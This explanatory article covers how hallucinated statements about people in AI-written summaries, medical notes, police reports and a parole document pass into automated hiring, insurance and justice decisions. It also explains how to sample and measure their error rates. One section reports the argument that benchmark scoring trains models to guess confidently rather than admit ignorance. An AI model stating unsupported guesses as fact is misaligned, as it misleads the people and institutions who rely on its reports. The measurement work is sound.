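# Errors in AI-Generated Statements About People That Feed Other Automated Decision Systems

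## How AI-written statements about people reach automated decisions

Generative AI now drafts many of the documents that institutions keep about people. It summarises job applications, turns body-camera recordings into police reports and writes up medical appointments. Other software then reads those documents to rank applicants, sort claims or search case files. If the AI's text contains a falsehood about someone, the later software treats it the same as the true statements around it, and the person may lose a job or a benefit as a result.

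A *chain* is a series of systems in which the output of one is the input of the next, ending in a decision about a person. Each system or person in the series is a *link*, and a *handoff* is the point where one link passes its output to the next. A *generated statement* is a claim about a person, true or false, that a generative AI system wrote. The *source record* is the recording, document or form the system based it on. A *downstream system* is any system that takes in a generated statement or something derived from one. A *material error* is one that could change a decision about the person. Misspelling the name of a nurse's primary school, for example, would rarely affect a hospital's decision. Material errors often affect decisions through a *flag*, a mark in a record that lowers the person's standing in a later decision.

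### How a language model writes a false statement

Most AI that writes text is a language model. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, adjusting it until it gives a high probability to that kind of text. The model writes by repeatedly producing a likely next word or piece of a word, based on what came before. When told to summarise a ten-page file, it produces text that is probable as a summary of that file. The text is usually true, but a sentence can be likely to appear in a summary of a nurse's file and still be false of that nurse.

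Language models can produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples about Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. A DeepSeek model was asked for his birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Three popular chatbots were asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different plausible title, and none had the right title or year. The tests used models from May 2025 without web search.

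The explanation in the paper compares writing with classifying. A classifier is a program that picks a label from a fixed list, such as "licence valid" or "licence expired". Kalai and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts statements into valid ones and errors, on a test that mixes the two half and half. Any language model can do this job: one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that

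$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of errors in what the model writes, and err with the subscript iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of statements that it misclassifies. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and it tends to be small after the first stage of training. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. If nothing in the training text points to the right date, the classifier can only guess, so its error rate is near one half and the bound puts the share of false birthday statements close to one. The paper gives a rule of thumb that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays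 wrong before further training.

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so developers who tune their models to such tests get models that guess.

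It is less clear how much of this applies to summaries, because the birthday result is about recall, whereas a model that summarises a file has the file in front of it. Models still make mistakes about material they are given. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek's model answered two or three in ten separate trials. The paper calls an error that contradicts the supplied material an intrinsic hallucination. The bound doesn't show how often summaries of people's files contain such errors, but it does give a reason to worry about gaps in those files. Like birthdays, the dates and outcomes in a stranger's life follow no pattern that a model could have learned, so a model that fills a gap is probably making something up.

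Errors in AI-written summaries are harder to measure than classifier errors. A classifier's label appears in a known place and can take only a few values, so anyone with a few hundred correctly labelled cases can count how often it is wrong. A summary can contain a false sentence anywhere, about any aspect of a person's life, including aspects the institution never thought to test.

### The nursing agency

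An imaginary nursing agency shows how the parts fit together. It supplies nurses to hospitals and receives far more applications than its staff can read, so it has set up a chain:

1. A language model reads each applicant's file (CV, licence record, references, notes from a phone interview) and writes a one-page summary.
2. A second program reads the summary and fills in fields: years of experience, licence status, specialities, disciplinary finding yes or no.
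3. A third program turns the fields into a score out of 100.
4. Applicants with a score below 60 get a rejection email. Nobody opens their files.

For example, a former ward manager writes in a reference for one applicant, Ms Duarte, that Duarte reported a colleague's drug error and gave evidence at the disciplinary hearing. The language model shortens this to "Duarte was involved in disciplinary proceedings over a drug error", and the second program sets the disciplinary field to "yes". That entry lowers her score from 78 to 48, which is below the cut-off.

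The summary's sentence is almost true, since Duarte was involved in the proceedings as a witness. The outright falsehood appears only at the first handoff, when the second program has to turn a vague phrase into a yes or no. By the time the score is computed, the error looks exactly like a classifier's wrong label, and someone who inspected only the fields would look for the fault in the second program. The reference letter still contains the correct account, but only the first program reads it.

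Researchers have built similar systems. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on judging seniority from CVs, describes experimental systems in which several models screen candidates together. One extracts structured information, another scores the candidate, and another writes a summary. The paper cites an elevenfold speed-up over manual review. It lists the summary last, which suggests that people are meant to read it, whereas the agency's summary comes first and a program reads it.

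None of the real episodes that follow shows the agency's full chain, from a generated falsehood to a decision that a program made alone. In Heber City and in Tasmania, a person stood between the AI's text and any consequence, and the recruitment tests that included an automatic cut-off used invented applicants. Such a case may well have happened somewhere without becoming public, because a person in Duarte's position gets an email without reasons and so has nothing to take to a court or a newspaper.

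### Job applications

In recruitment, employers commonly use an applicant tracking system to collect applications, build a profile of each candidate and move candidates from stage to stage. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a general design for adding a language model to this process. The next step depends on the form of the model's output. A recommendation to shortlist may go to a recruiter for approval, while separate assessments of each qualification may feed an automated selection rule. Roy and colleagues point out that even when a recruiter makes the formal decision, the system can influence which applications get attention and how a candidate is described before that decision.

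They also tested how the form of the output affects the judgment, using 210 CVs for 14 job roles, four language models and six ways of asking. Numerical scores generally tracked real differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did. When the models compared two candidates, the order of the CVs changed which one they picked. Because the models judged the CVs themselves, the experiment shows how a scoring step behaves on good input, but not how it behaves on a faulty summary.

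For its investigation *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The group invented candidates for two jobs, gave candidates for the same job identical CVs, and had each apply to an identical listing. Talenteria's match scores for the legal officer candidates ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The group then set a screening threshold of 6, below which the platform was supposed to move candidates into a "Reject" folder. The platform applied the threshold inconsistently, rejecting two technologist candidates who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

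Both platforms also wrote short summaries of how well each candidate fitted, and the wording varied between identical candidates. One Talenteria summary put a candidate's relevant experience at under three years, short of a seven-year threshold for a higher score, yet the candidate got 7 out of 10. On Manatal, adding a language requirement raised a score from 60% to 70% although the CV listed no language qualifications. The platform gave no explanation, but the software may have treated a CV written in English as evidence of English. The tests show that products on sale include both AI-written text and an automatic cut-off, and that the same CV could score on either side of that cut-off. They do not show that a false sentence in a summary lowers a score, because Privacy International could not establish how either product computes its scores.

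It can be unclear whether a person or a program makes the decision. The employer sets the threshold, the software sorts candidates by it, and a recruiter can move a candidate back by hand. The group could not tell whether a rejected applicant would get an automatic message. Talenteria replied that its product is not meant to be the sole basis for rejecting anyone and that employers remain responsible. It also said that it had since moved to newer models and now lets recruiters override the match score. Manatal did not respond. The UK's data protection regulator, whose guidance the group cites, considers the degree and quality of human review when judging whether a decision is automated, so the same software may support decisions at one firm and make them at another. Applicants' claims are so far mostly allegations, such as those in the American lawsuit Kistler v. Eightfold over profiles that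 a hiring platform compiled.

### Medical notes and insurers

Doctors increasingly use software that records a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then checks and signs. In the United States, a coder or another program converts the note into standard diagnosis and procedure codes, which go to the patient's insurer in a claim. The insurer's software checks the claim against its rules, and the insurer may request the note before approving an expensive treatment. Life and disability insurers also request medical records when someone applies for cover. If a drafted note includes a history of smoking that nobody mentioned, that history can reach the coder, the health insurer, and any life or disability insurer, and some of them will see only a code.

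AI-written statements about people are routinely passed to automated decision systems, but the resulting harm has only been alleged, and the best-known allegations do not involve AI-written statements. In Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth, a 2023 lawsuit, families allege that the insurer relied on a prediction program, nH Predict, to cut off nursing care that patients' doctors had recommended. The company denies that the program makes coverage decisions. Even if the families prove all their claims, they will have shown only a bad prediction and a possibly automated denial of care.

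### Police reports

In December 2025, the police department in Heber City, Utah, began testing two programs that write reports from body-camera footage: Draft One, from Axon, and Code Four, from a start-up. According to FOX 13 News' *Ribbit ribbit! Artificial Intelligence programs used by Heber City police*, Draft One produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, after the camera picked up the sound of Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," a Sergeant Keel told the station. Axios covered the incident for a national audience in January in *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026).

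The recording was accurate, since the film was audible at the scene. The error arose when the software turned the sound into a narrative and attached part of the film's plot to a real person. Keel put the time saved by AI at six to eight hours a week, and department officials said that they planned to keep using the technology and had only to choose a system. KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) reported that by May 2026 Police Chief Parker Sever was crediting the software with cutting an hour's report to about ten minutes, with officers reviewing the result. FOX 13 News mentions no suspect, no charge and no other system that took in the frog text, so the documented part is one false generated statement that the department noticed.

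SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a commentary, calls the frog the safest error the technology can make, because no sergeant would approve it. It is more concerned about a report that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he reached toward it, because the wrong word describes a man going for a gun. An officer's own draft might have included "it appeared that", which tells later readers how sure the officer was, whereas the software tends to write everything with the same confidence.

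Police in Lafayette, Indiana, spent seven months testing Form One, an Axon product that fills in the boxes on police forms. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes officers' emails that Forbes obtained through a records request. Form One had trouble getting names and license plates right even when they were clearly stated in the footage. Axon responded that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. A wrong plate may spread to other systems more easily than any other error in this area, since police databases look people up by plate number.

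A finished police report goes to a supervisor, then often to a prosecutor, and stays in the department's records, where software has begun to read it. Code Four sells a companion product, Insights, which its co-founder described in sponsored content for a police trade site. He said it combines records, jail data, phone extractions, call logs and case files so that a detective can query them together, and that it can draft warrants and affidavits. SmarterArticles reports no case in which a false AI-written report led to a false warrant this way. People also still make the formal decisions, from the officer who files the report to the prosecutor who charges and the judge who signs.

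The first of those people may not catch much. In a May 2026 study, summarised by SmarterArticles, the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues gave police reports to 92 experienced supervisors, who did no better than chance at telling which ones AI had drafted. A defence lawyer can't always compare the edited report with the AI's original either, since Wyoming, for one, has no law that specifically requires police to keep the original once an officer has edited it.

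### Parole and social-work files

Social workers use software that drafts notes from recorded visits. The notes go into a case file that the next worker, a court or a benefits office may rely on for years. Some authorities also use scoring programs. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced one that scores reports of child neglect and abuse from county data, and a human call screener uses the score to help decide whether to investigate. The program works on database fields, so a false sentence in a visit note could affect the score only if it were first entered in one of those fields.

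The parole case is better documented and involves no scoring program. In 2010 a Tasmanian jury convicted Susan Neill-Fraser of murdering her partner, Bob Chappell, who had disappeared from the couple's yacht off Hobart on Australia Day 2009. She served 13 years and left prison on parole in October 2022. She has always maintained her innocence, and all her appeals have failed. Pulse Tasmania's *Parole board lifts media gag order on convicted murderer Susan Neill-Fraser* reports that the Parole Board of Tasmania forbade her in December 2024 to claim innocence or wrongful conviction through any media outlet, that the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal organisation, challenged this in the Supreme Court of Tasmania in April 2025, and that the board replaced the condition with a broader one in May. According to The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser*,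 the new condition also covered third parties and other public platforms.

The parole board said it imposed the condition on the parolee's speech to spare Chappell's family and friends further distress. AAP's *Battle for documents in killer's parole challenge* reported that the parolee's lawyers went to court for the papers that had been before the board. One was a "rationale document" by the board's secretary, Ben Hancock, which cited earlier cases in support of the condition and examples of similar conditions elsewhere. In August 2026 the lawyers told the court that the cases did not exist, according to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026), and the board withdrew the condition on 25 August. The condition had restricted her speech for about twenty months, and a breach could have sent her back to prison for the seven years left of her sentence.

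The court dealt with the matter on 15 September. *Murderer's 'gag order' lifted after AI error discovered* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that the court heard the examples from elsewhere were also "AI hallucinations". The Human Rights Law Centre was slightly more cautious, calling the authorities "likely" AI-generated. The state conceded that the board had relied on the document. Justice Stephen Estcourt lifted the condition because the board had imposed it without procedural fairness and because it was legally unreasonable and uncertain. Those grounds would also apply to a bad decision based on a document that a person had written without AI.

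Hancock's document cited invented legal precedents, but nobody has shown that it contained a false statement about Neill-Fraser herself, and a human board made the decision. It is also hard to know whether the fake cases changed the outcome. Her lawyer, Patrick Coleridge, told the court that the document "argued forcefully" for the condition, but the board might have imposed it anyway because of the family's distress. The handoff is what this case shares with Duarte's. The board received a finished document from a trusted colleague and acted on it, and apparently nobody looked up the citations until the other side's lawyers did.

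One possible explanation for this is what the legal academic Felicity Bell calls "verification drift", in which people under time pressure check AI output less and less as it keeps proving useful (quoted in Banks, 2026, *AI injustice*). Parole decisions are also made largely behind closed doors, as Neill-Fraser's lawyers stress, and few parolees can afford a court challenge. Tasmania's Department of Justice has announced a review of how far AI may have informed past parole decisions and whether it influenced their outcomes. The state government has also commissioned the firm KordaMentha to review the parole board. The terms of reference include any instance in which someone gave the board inaccurate or unreliable AI-generated material (Carolino, 2026, *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*).

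## Measuring how often the AI-written statements are wrong

The frog in the Heber City report and the invented cases in Tasmania are known because someone noticed them. To learn how often software makes such mistakes, an institution has to check a random sample of texts. At the nursing agency, a checker might take ten summaries, split each into individual claims, compare every claim with the applicant's file, sort the errors by type and decide which are material.

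### Checking one claim at a time

A sentence can contain several claims. "Duarte has eleven years' experience on surgical wards and holds a current licence" contains three: how long she has worked, on what kind of ward, and whether her licence is current. Any one of them can be wrong while the others are right, so the checker marks each separately. Researchers call these individual claims atomic facts. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, a language model splits answers to medical questions into atomic facts and marks each as true or false against documents it looks up. A checker can do the same using a person's file instead.

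The checker asks whether the source record supports each claim, not whether the claim is true. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* explains that a statement can be correct and still have no basis in the document the model had to summarise. If the agency's summary calls Duarte a fluent Portuguese speaker but her file never mentions languages, the model has guessed, perhaps from her surname. The checker should count this as an error even if the guess is right, because the next applicant with a Portuguese surname may not speak the language.

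*Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* describes how evaluators used patient records to check AI-written explanations of why a patient might soon return to the emergency department. If an explanation cited a heart rate of 120, they looked for that figure in the vital signs. If it mentioned frequent earlier visits, they checked the visit history. If it called the patient homeless, they checked whether the notes recorded this or the model had inferred it from demographic data.

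Checking each claim in a summary against the file cannot reveal what the summary leaves out. The sentence saying that Duarte "was involved in disciplinary proceedings over a drug error" passes this check because it is true, but it omits that she was a witness. So the checker also needs a list of the facts that a fair summary of each file must contain, preferably written by someone who had not yet read the summary.

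In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians wrote such lists for hospital patients, and several language models voted on whether each summary included each fact. The researchers compared the vote with the majority verdict of seven physicians, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The models' kappa was 81%, and a single physician's was 67%. One person's marking is therefore an imprecise standard, and the agency would do better to have two people mark the same claims and a third settle their disagreements.

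Whether an error is material depends on the decision that follows. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians rate errors in AI-drafted notes from 0 to 5 for the harm they could do if left uncorrected. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own, which counted as a 2. A life insurer pricing a policy might consider that error much more serious. The agency's checker should treat any error that could change one of the fields or the score as material, even if a doctor would think it trivial.

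### Types of error

An *invention* is a claim with no basis in the source record. The physicians who worked with Taylor and colleagues found an unsupported history of osteoporosis and an instruction, not in the doctor's plan, to take aspirin for ankle pain.

An *omission* leaves out a fact that the text should contain. One note left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, said in an interview in The Hospitalist that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. He added that software that only listens cannot record what a clinician sees but does not say aloud.

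In a *wrong speaker or wrong person* error, the information is in the recording but the software attributes it to someone else. The spouse's medication is one example. In another note, the software attributed a clinician's comment about a side effect to the patient. The Heber City frog is also this kind of error, because the film's soundtrack was in the recording.

A *changed degree of certainty* turns a guarded or conditional statement into a flat one, or the reverse. One clinician told a patient to continue a medicine under certain conditions, and the note recorded an instruction to take it for a month. The agency would have the same problem if a referee wrote that Duarte "may have left over pay" and the summary stated it as fact.

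An *inference stated as fact* is a plausible guess that the text presents as part of the record. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* includes an example from simulated primary-care records. An AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. The doctor had actually increased it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show how well the disease was controlled.

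Some errors fit two types, and simpler schemes exist. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, on newborn intensive care, has three categories: omissions, unsupported assertions, and contradictions, where the chart and the summary disagree on a point. Three categories are easier to apply consistently than five, but five make it easier to trace the cause of errors. For instance, repeated wrong-speaker errors suggest that the software is failing to separate the voices in the phone interview.

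### Error rates in medical notes

Much of the measurement so far comes from medicine, particularly from tests of AI scribes, software that drafts doctors' notes. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of these drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the software had included real remarks by accident or attributed them to the wrong person. About two-thirds of the drafts had no reported fault. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, a physician rated at least one error 4 or 5, meaning a risk of serious harm. Taylor and colleagues published these figures in April 2026, but the software dates from mid-2024, so the figures are a limited guide to current products.

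The true error rates at Davis may have been higher. The physicians rated notes from their own consultations, typically about four hours later, and relied largely on memory instead of comparing each claim with a recording. They were also volunteers, and most of them rated fewer notes than the project team had asked for, which could have made the measured rates too high or too low.

A Canadian test covered more products with less material. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the province's purchasing agency sent the same two simulated consultations to every company that wanted to sell it a scribe, and medical professionals marked the resulting notes. Of the 20 scribes the agency went on to approve, nine invented content, including "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Twelve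 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Seventeen missed details of a patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These figures count products, so a scribe that got one drug wrong counts the same as a scribe that got five wrong. They may also make the products look more accurate than they are. The evaluators did not watch the companies process the recordings, and the only safeguard against running a recording several times and submitting the best result was a signed statement. Accuracy made up 4% of the marks, and a company could score zero on it and still win approval.

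A group led by Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, examined five scribe platforms in a 2025 study. According to The Hospitalist, each case produced an average of three errors that could have caused a patient moderate or serious harm.

The mix of errors varies between products. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care. All six left something out at least once, but the evaluators saw no errors in names or numbers. The scribe in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, which uses video as well as sound, mostly made other kinds of error. Researchers compared 2,160 data points from its notes with a human-made version and found 46 errors (about 2%), of which only ten were omissions. Nine of the 46 were wrong dates of birth,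 and one changed a prawn allergy to no known allergies. A wrong date of birth matters little to a doctor with the patient in the room, but software often uses it to match records.

That 2% can't be compared directly with the 18% of Davis drafts that had omissions, because the first is a share of data points and the second a share of notes. A note contains many claims, so the same software can have a low rate by the first measure and a high one by the second. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, and differences of this kind probably explain part of that range. The paper also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed how the errors might affect patients.

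### Social work, policing and transcription

The evidence from social work comes from interviews. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, consulted 39 social workers in 17 local authorities who had experience of AI transcription tools. According to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, published in February 2026, one of them caught a tool recording suicidal thoughts in a client who had never mentioned any. Another said that wrong names ended up on a child's file because a colleague had not properly proofread a draft. Such interviews show that these errors happen and that some stay in official records, but they cannot be used to measure how often.

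In December 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, advised police departments not to use AI to draft reports. Techdirt's *ACLU Points Out More Problems With AI-Generated Police Reports* (2024) quotes ACLU analyst Jay Stanley, whose concerns included unreliability, bias and the effect on officers' memories. These concerns are reasons to expect errors, but they don't show how common errors are. The later problems in Heber City and Lafayette show some of the forms the errors take, but they don't provide an error rate either.

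A police department is well placed to measure how often its AI-written reports are wrong, because it holds the footage and can check each claim in a report against it. An officer may have added something the camera missed, so the checker should mark a claim that isn't in the footage as unsupported and ask the officer about it before calling it an error.

Errors can also enter before any summary exists, when software turns speech into text. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites a 2024 finding by Koenecke and colleagues, now dated, that OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper had made up misleading content in transcripts of medical conversations. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes Dutch-language notes in which a scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no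 fun. If the agency checks its summary of a phone interview against the transcript instead of the recording, which is the source record, it will miss mistakes in the transcript.

### Errors in human-written records

An error rate for AI-written text shows how many people its errors may harm. People also make mistakes when they write records, so determining whether the software made the records worse requires an error rate for human-written text too.

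The largest gap between AI and human notes comes from a study at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs health care for former members of the US armed forces. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case. For a patient with acute low back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The clinicians had no next patient waiting, so their notes may have been better than usual. The score also covers qualities such as organisation and brevity, so it can't be converted into a number of errors.

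Other comparisons are much closer. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital in April 2025 without knowing which were AI-generated. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* comes from an outpatient trial. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the oldest of the three, dates from before 2025 and covers the notes that emergency doctors write when another team takes over a patient. All scores in the table are out of 5. The first row shows medians and the others show averages.

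| Comparison | Size | Correctness: AI / people | Completeness: AI / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* | 292 pairs | 5.00 / 5.00 | 4.50 / 5.00 |
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | 18 pairs | 4.67 / 4.83 | 4.56 / 3.94 |
| *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* | 150 ratings of each kind | 4.52 / 4.90 | 4.00 / 4.16 |

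The AI texts were about as correct as the human ones in the Dutch hospital and somewhat less correct in the other two. A group of texts can have a good median score even if a minority of them are bad. In the Dutch hospital, the AI's and the physicians' summaries had the same median score for correctness, but both reviewers trusted only 85.3% of the AI's, compared with 95.5% of the physicians', and they rejected nine of the AI's outright.

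Some evidence favours the software. *Clinical Text Summarization*, also from before 2025, reported that models adapted to the task invented content less often than human experts did. In the simulated primary-care records with the diabetes example, raters preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 cases, and one clinician's summary left out something significant. Intensive care staff also often leave things out of the notes they write, according to *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*. Some of the British social workers felt the software recorded things they would have forgotten.

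These comparisons mostly concern unedited AI text. Anderson told an interviewer that there was no research yet on the notes that go into the chart after clinicians edit them. The Davis data give some idea of how much editing changes a draft. Across 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left about one note in seven untouched. An insurer that requests such a note will often get something close to the draft, including any errors the physician missed.

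The agency could get its own baseline by having staff summarise the same files and giving the checker both versions without saying which is which. Showing that the model halves the error rate, say from 4% of claims to 2%, would take a bigger sample than most people expect.

### How many claims to check

Suppose the checker goes through 300 claims, finds no errors and reports that the summaries are accurate. If the true error rate is *p* and the claims are independent of one another, the chance that all 300 turn out correct is

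$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If 1% of the statements are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of about 300 is roughly 5%. A clean sample of that size is therefore fairly good evidence against error rates above 1%, but weak evidence against lower rates. Statisticians use the rule of three for the general case: if *n* checks find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

Now suppose the checker finds six errors. The best estimate is 6/300, or 2%, but another sample of 300 would probably give a somewhat different number. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty: in repeated sampling, about 95% of the intervals that the method produces contain the true rate. One common method, the Wilson interval, is

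$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of errors in the sample, *n* is the number of claims and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 0.02 and 300 it runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. The agency's summaries could contain twice as many errors as the estimate, or half as many. For the 46 errors in 2,160 data points, the same formula gives 1.6% to 2.8%. To pin down a rate near 2% to within half a percentage point either way, the agency would need about 3,000 claims.

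Material errors are rarer, so their rate is harder to estimate precisely. If only one of the six errors could change a decision, the interval for the material error rate runs from about 0.06% to 1.9%, a thirtyfold range.

Comparing the model with staff also takes a large sample. With 300 claims from each, a difference between six errors and twelve could easily be due to chance. If the true error rates were 2% and 4%, the agency would need about 1,140 claims from each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

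The calculation also assumes that claims are independent, and claims from the same summary usually are not. A muddled file or a bad phone line can spoil several at once. The usual correction divides the sample size by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of claims from each summary and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within a summary. With ten summaries of 30 claims each and a modest ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 2.45, so the 300 claims are worth about 122 independent ones, and a clean result leaves room for a rate of about 2.4%. Three claims from each of 100 summaries would be worth about 273. That means opening more files, but for the same number of claims it gives a much tighter estimate.

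### Errors concentrated in one group

An accurate overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 30 of the agency's 300 claims concern applicants it interviewed through an interpreter, and five of the six errors are among those 30. The overall error rate is 2%, but the rate is about 17% for claims about interpreted applicants and about 0.4% for the rest.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated consultations in which the interpreters' versions contained 20 errors, and counted how many appeared in the notes of two AI scribes. One scribe carried over 11 and the other 12. Most were errors in what the patient had said. One scribe carried over eight of those ten errors and the other all ten, compared with three and two of the ten errors in what the clinician had said. A checker who compared the note only with the interpreter's words would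 miss these errors, so the check has to go back to what the patient said in the original language.

Accents and speech disorders raise the same concern, because a scribe that transcribes a group's speech less accurately will write worse notes about them. Ontario's auditors named accents as a risk and found that the purchasing agency had asked companies to describe their controls against bias without requiring any test results. Two of the five visits in the veterans' study included non-English accents, but The Hospitalist gives no separate figure for accents and reports wider gaps between AI and human notes only for background noise and a masked speaker. An institution that serves many people with strong accents, or with slurred speech after a stroke, should sample their recordings separately. It needs more than a handful, because even if 30 sampled claims from a group contain no errors, the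 group's error rate could still be nearly 10%.

Some differences between groups appear only when many texts are compared. The Davis physicians reported bias in only four of the 356 drafts, but someone reading one note cannot tell whether notes about women generally mention fewer symptoms than notes about men. One test is to give the software the same care record twice, changing the name and pronouns the second time, and compare the summaries. Privacy International did something similar with its identical CVs. If the summaries differ by gender over many records and repeated runs, the person's circumstances cannot be the reason.

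The group may also have nothing to do with demographics. It might be applicants who gave evidence at a colleague's disciplinary hearing. If there are three of them among 1,000 applicants and the model garbles all three summaries, the agency's average hardly changes, and a random sample of ten summaries has about a 97% chance of including none of them. The agency would have to look for them deliberately, for example by searching the files for words such as "hearing" and "disciplinary" and checking the summary of every matching file.

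## Calculating what an early error does to the final decision

The error rate for the summaries covers only one step in the process. The nursing agency also needs to know how the error rates of all the steps combine, and how often errors change the final decision.

### Combining the error rates of several links

Suppose every link makes a mistake on a share *p* of the files it handles, and a mistake at one link makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. A file gets through one link intact with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that at least one of *k* links makes a mistake is

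$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The agency's chain has four links. With a 2% error rate at each, about 7.8% of files pick up at least one error. If the rates differ, a file's chance of getting through without an error is the product of its chances at each link. With rates of 5%, 2%, 0.5% and 0.1%, about 7.5% of files pick up at least one error, mostly at the link with the 5% rate.

But mistakes at different links often fall on the same files. A badly scanned licence can lead to a muddled sentence in the summary, which the extractor (the program that turns the summary into fields) is more likely to misread. If all four links fail on the same 2% of files, only 2% of files contain an error. Whatever the overlap, between 2% and 8% of files contain an error.

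*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' medical text. If three such judges work in sequence on a discharge summary and each is wrong 15% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 39%. With five judges, it is 56%. These figures are illustrative. The 15% is based on how often judges agreed with human experts, and none of the 49 studies in the review had measured how errors build up.

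The paper also gives a formula adjusted for judges whose errors are correlated. According to its text, correlation increases the 39%, but the printed formula lowers it to about 19% at the paper's assumed correlation of 0.6. A decrease is expected, because overlapping errors affect fewer files.

Correlation does its damage when links are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. If three judges vote on the same question, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which for independent judges has probability

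$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

If three judges each err 15% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 6.1% of the time. The paper prints 5.7% because it leaves out the case where all three are wrong. With a correlation of 0.6 between the judges' errors, the paper's estimate rises to 11.4%. Three judges then cost three times as much as one and remove only about a quarter of the errors.

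The 0.6 is a rough guess taken from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. This figure measures how similar the mistakes are, whereas the correlation between errors depends on how often two models are wrong on the same question.

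### From an error to a wrong decision

The agency rejects anyone who scores below 60, so the effect of an error depends on what the applicant would otherwise have scored. The share of applicants who get a wrong decision is therefore neither 7.8% nor 2%. The false disciplinary entry lowered Ms Duarte's score by 30 points, from 78 to 48. The same entry would lower another applicant's score from 95 to 65, and that applicant would pass with the false entry on file. An applicant with 61 points could fail because the summary left out a year of experience worth two points, and one with 40 would fail with or without an error.

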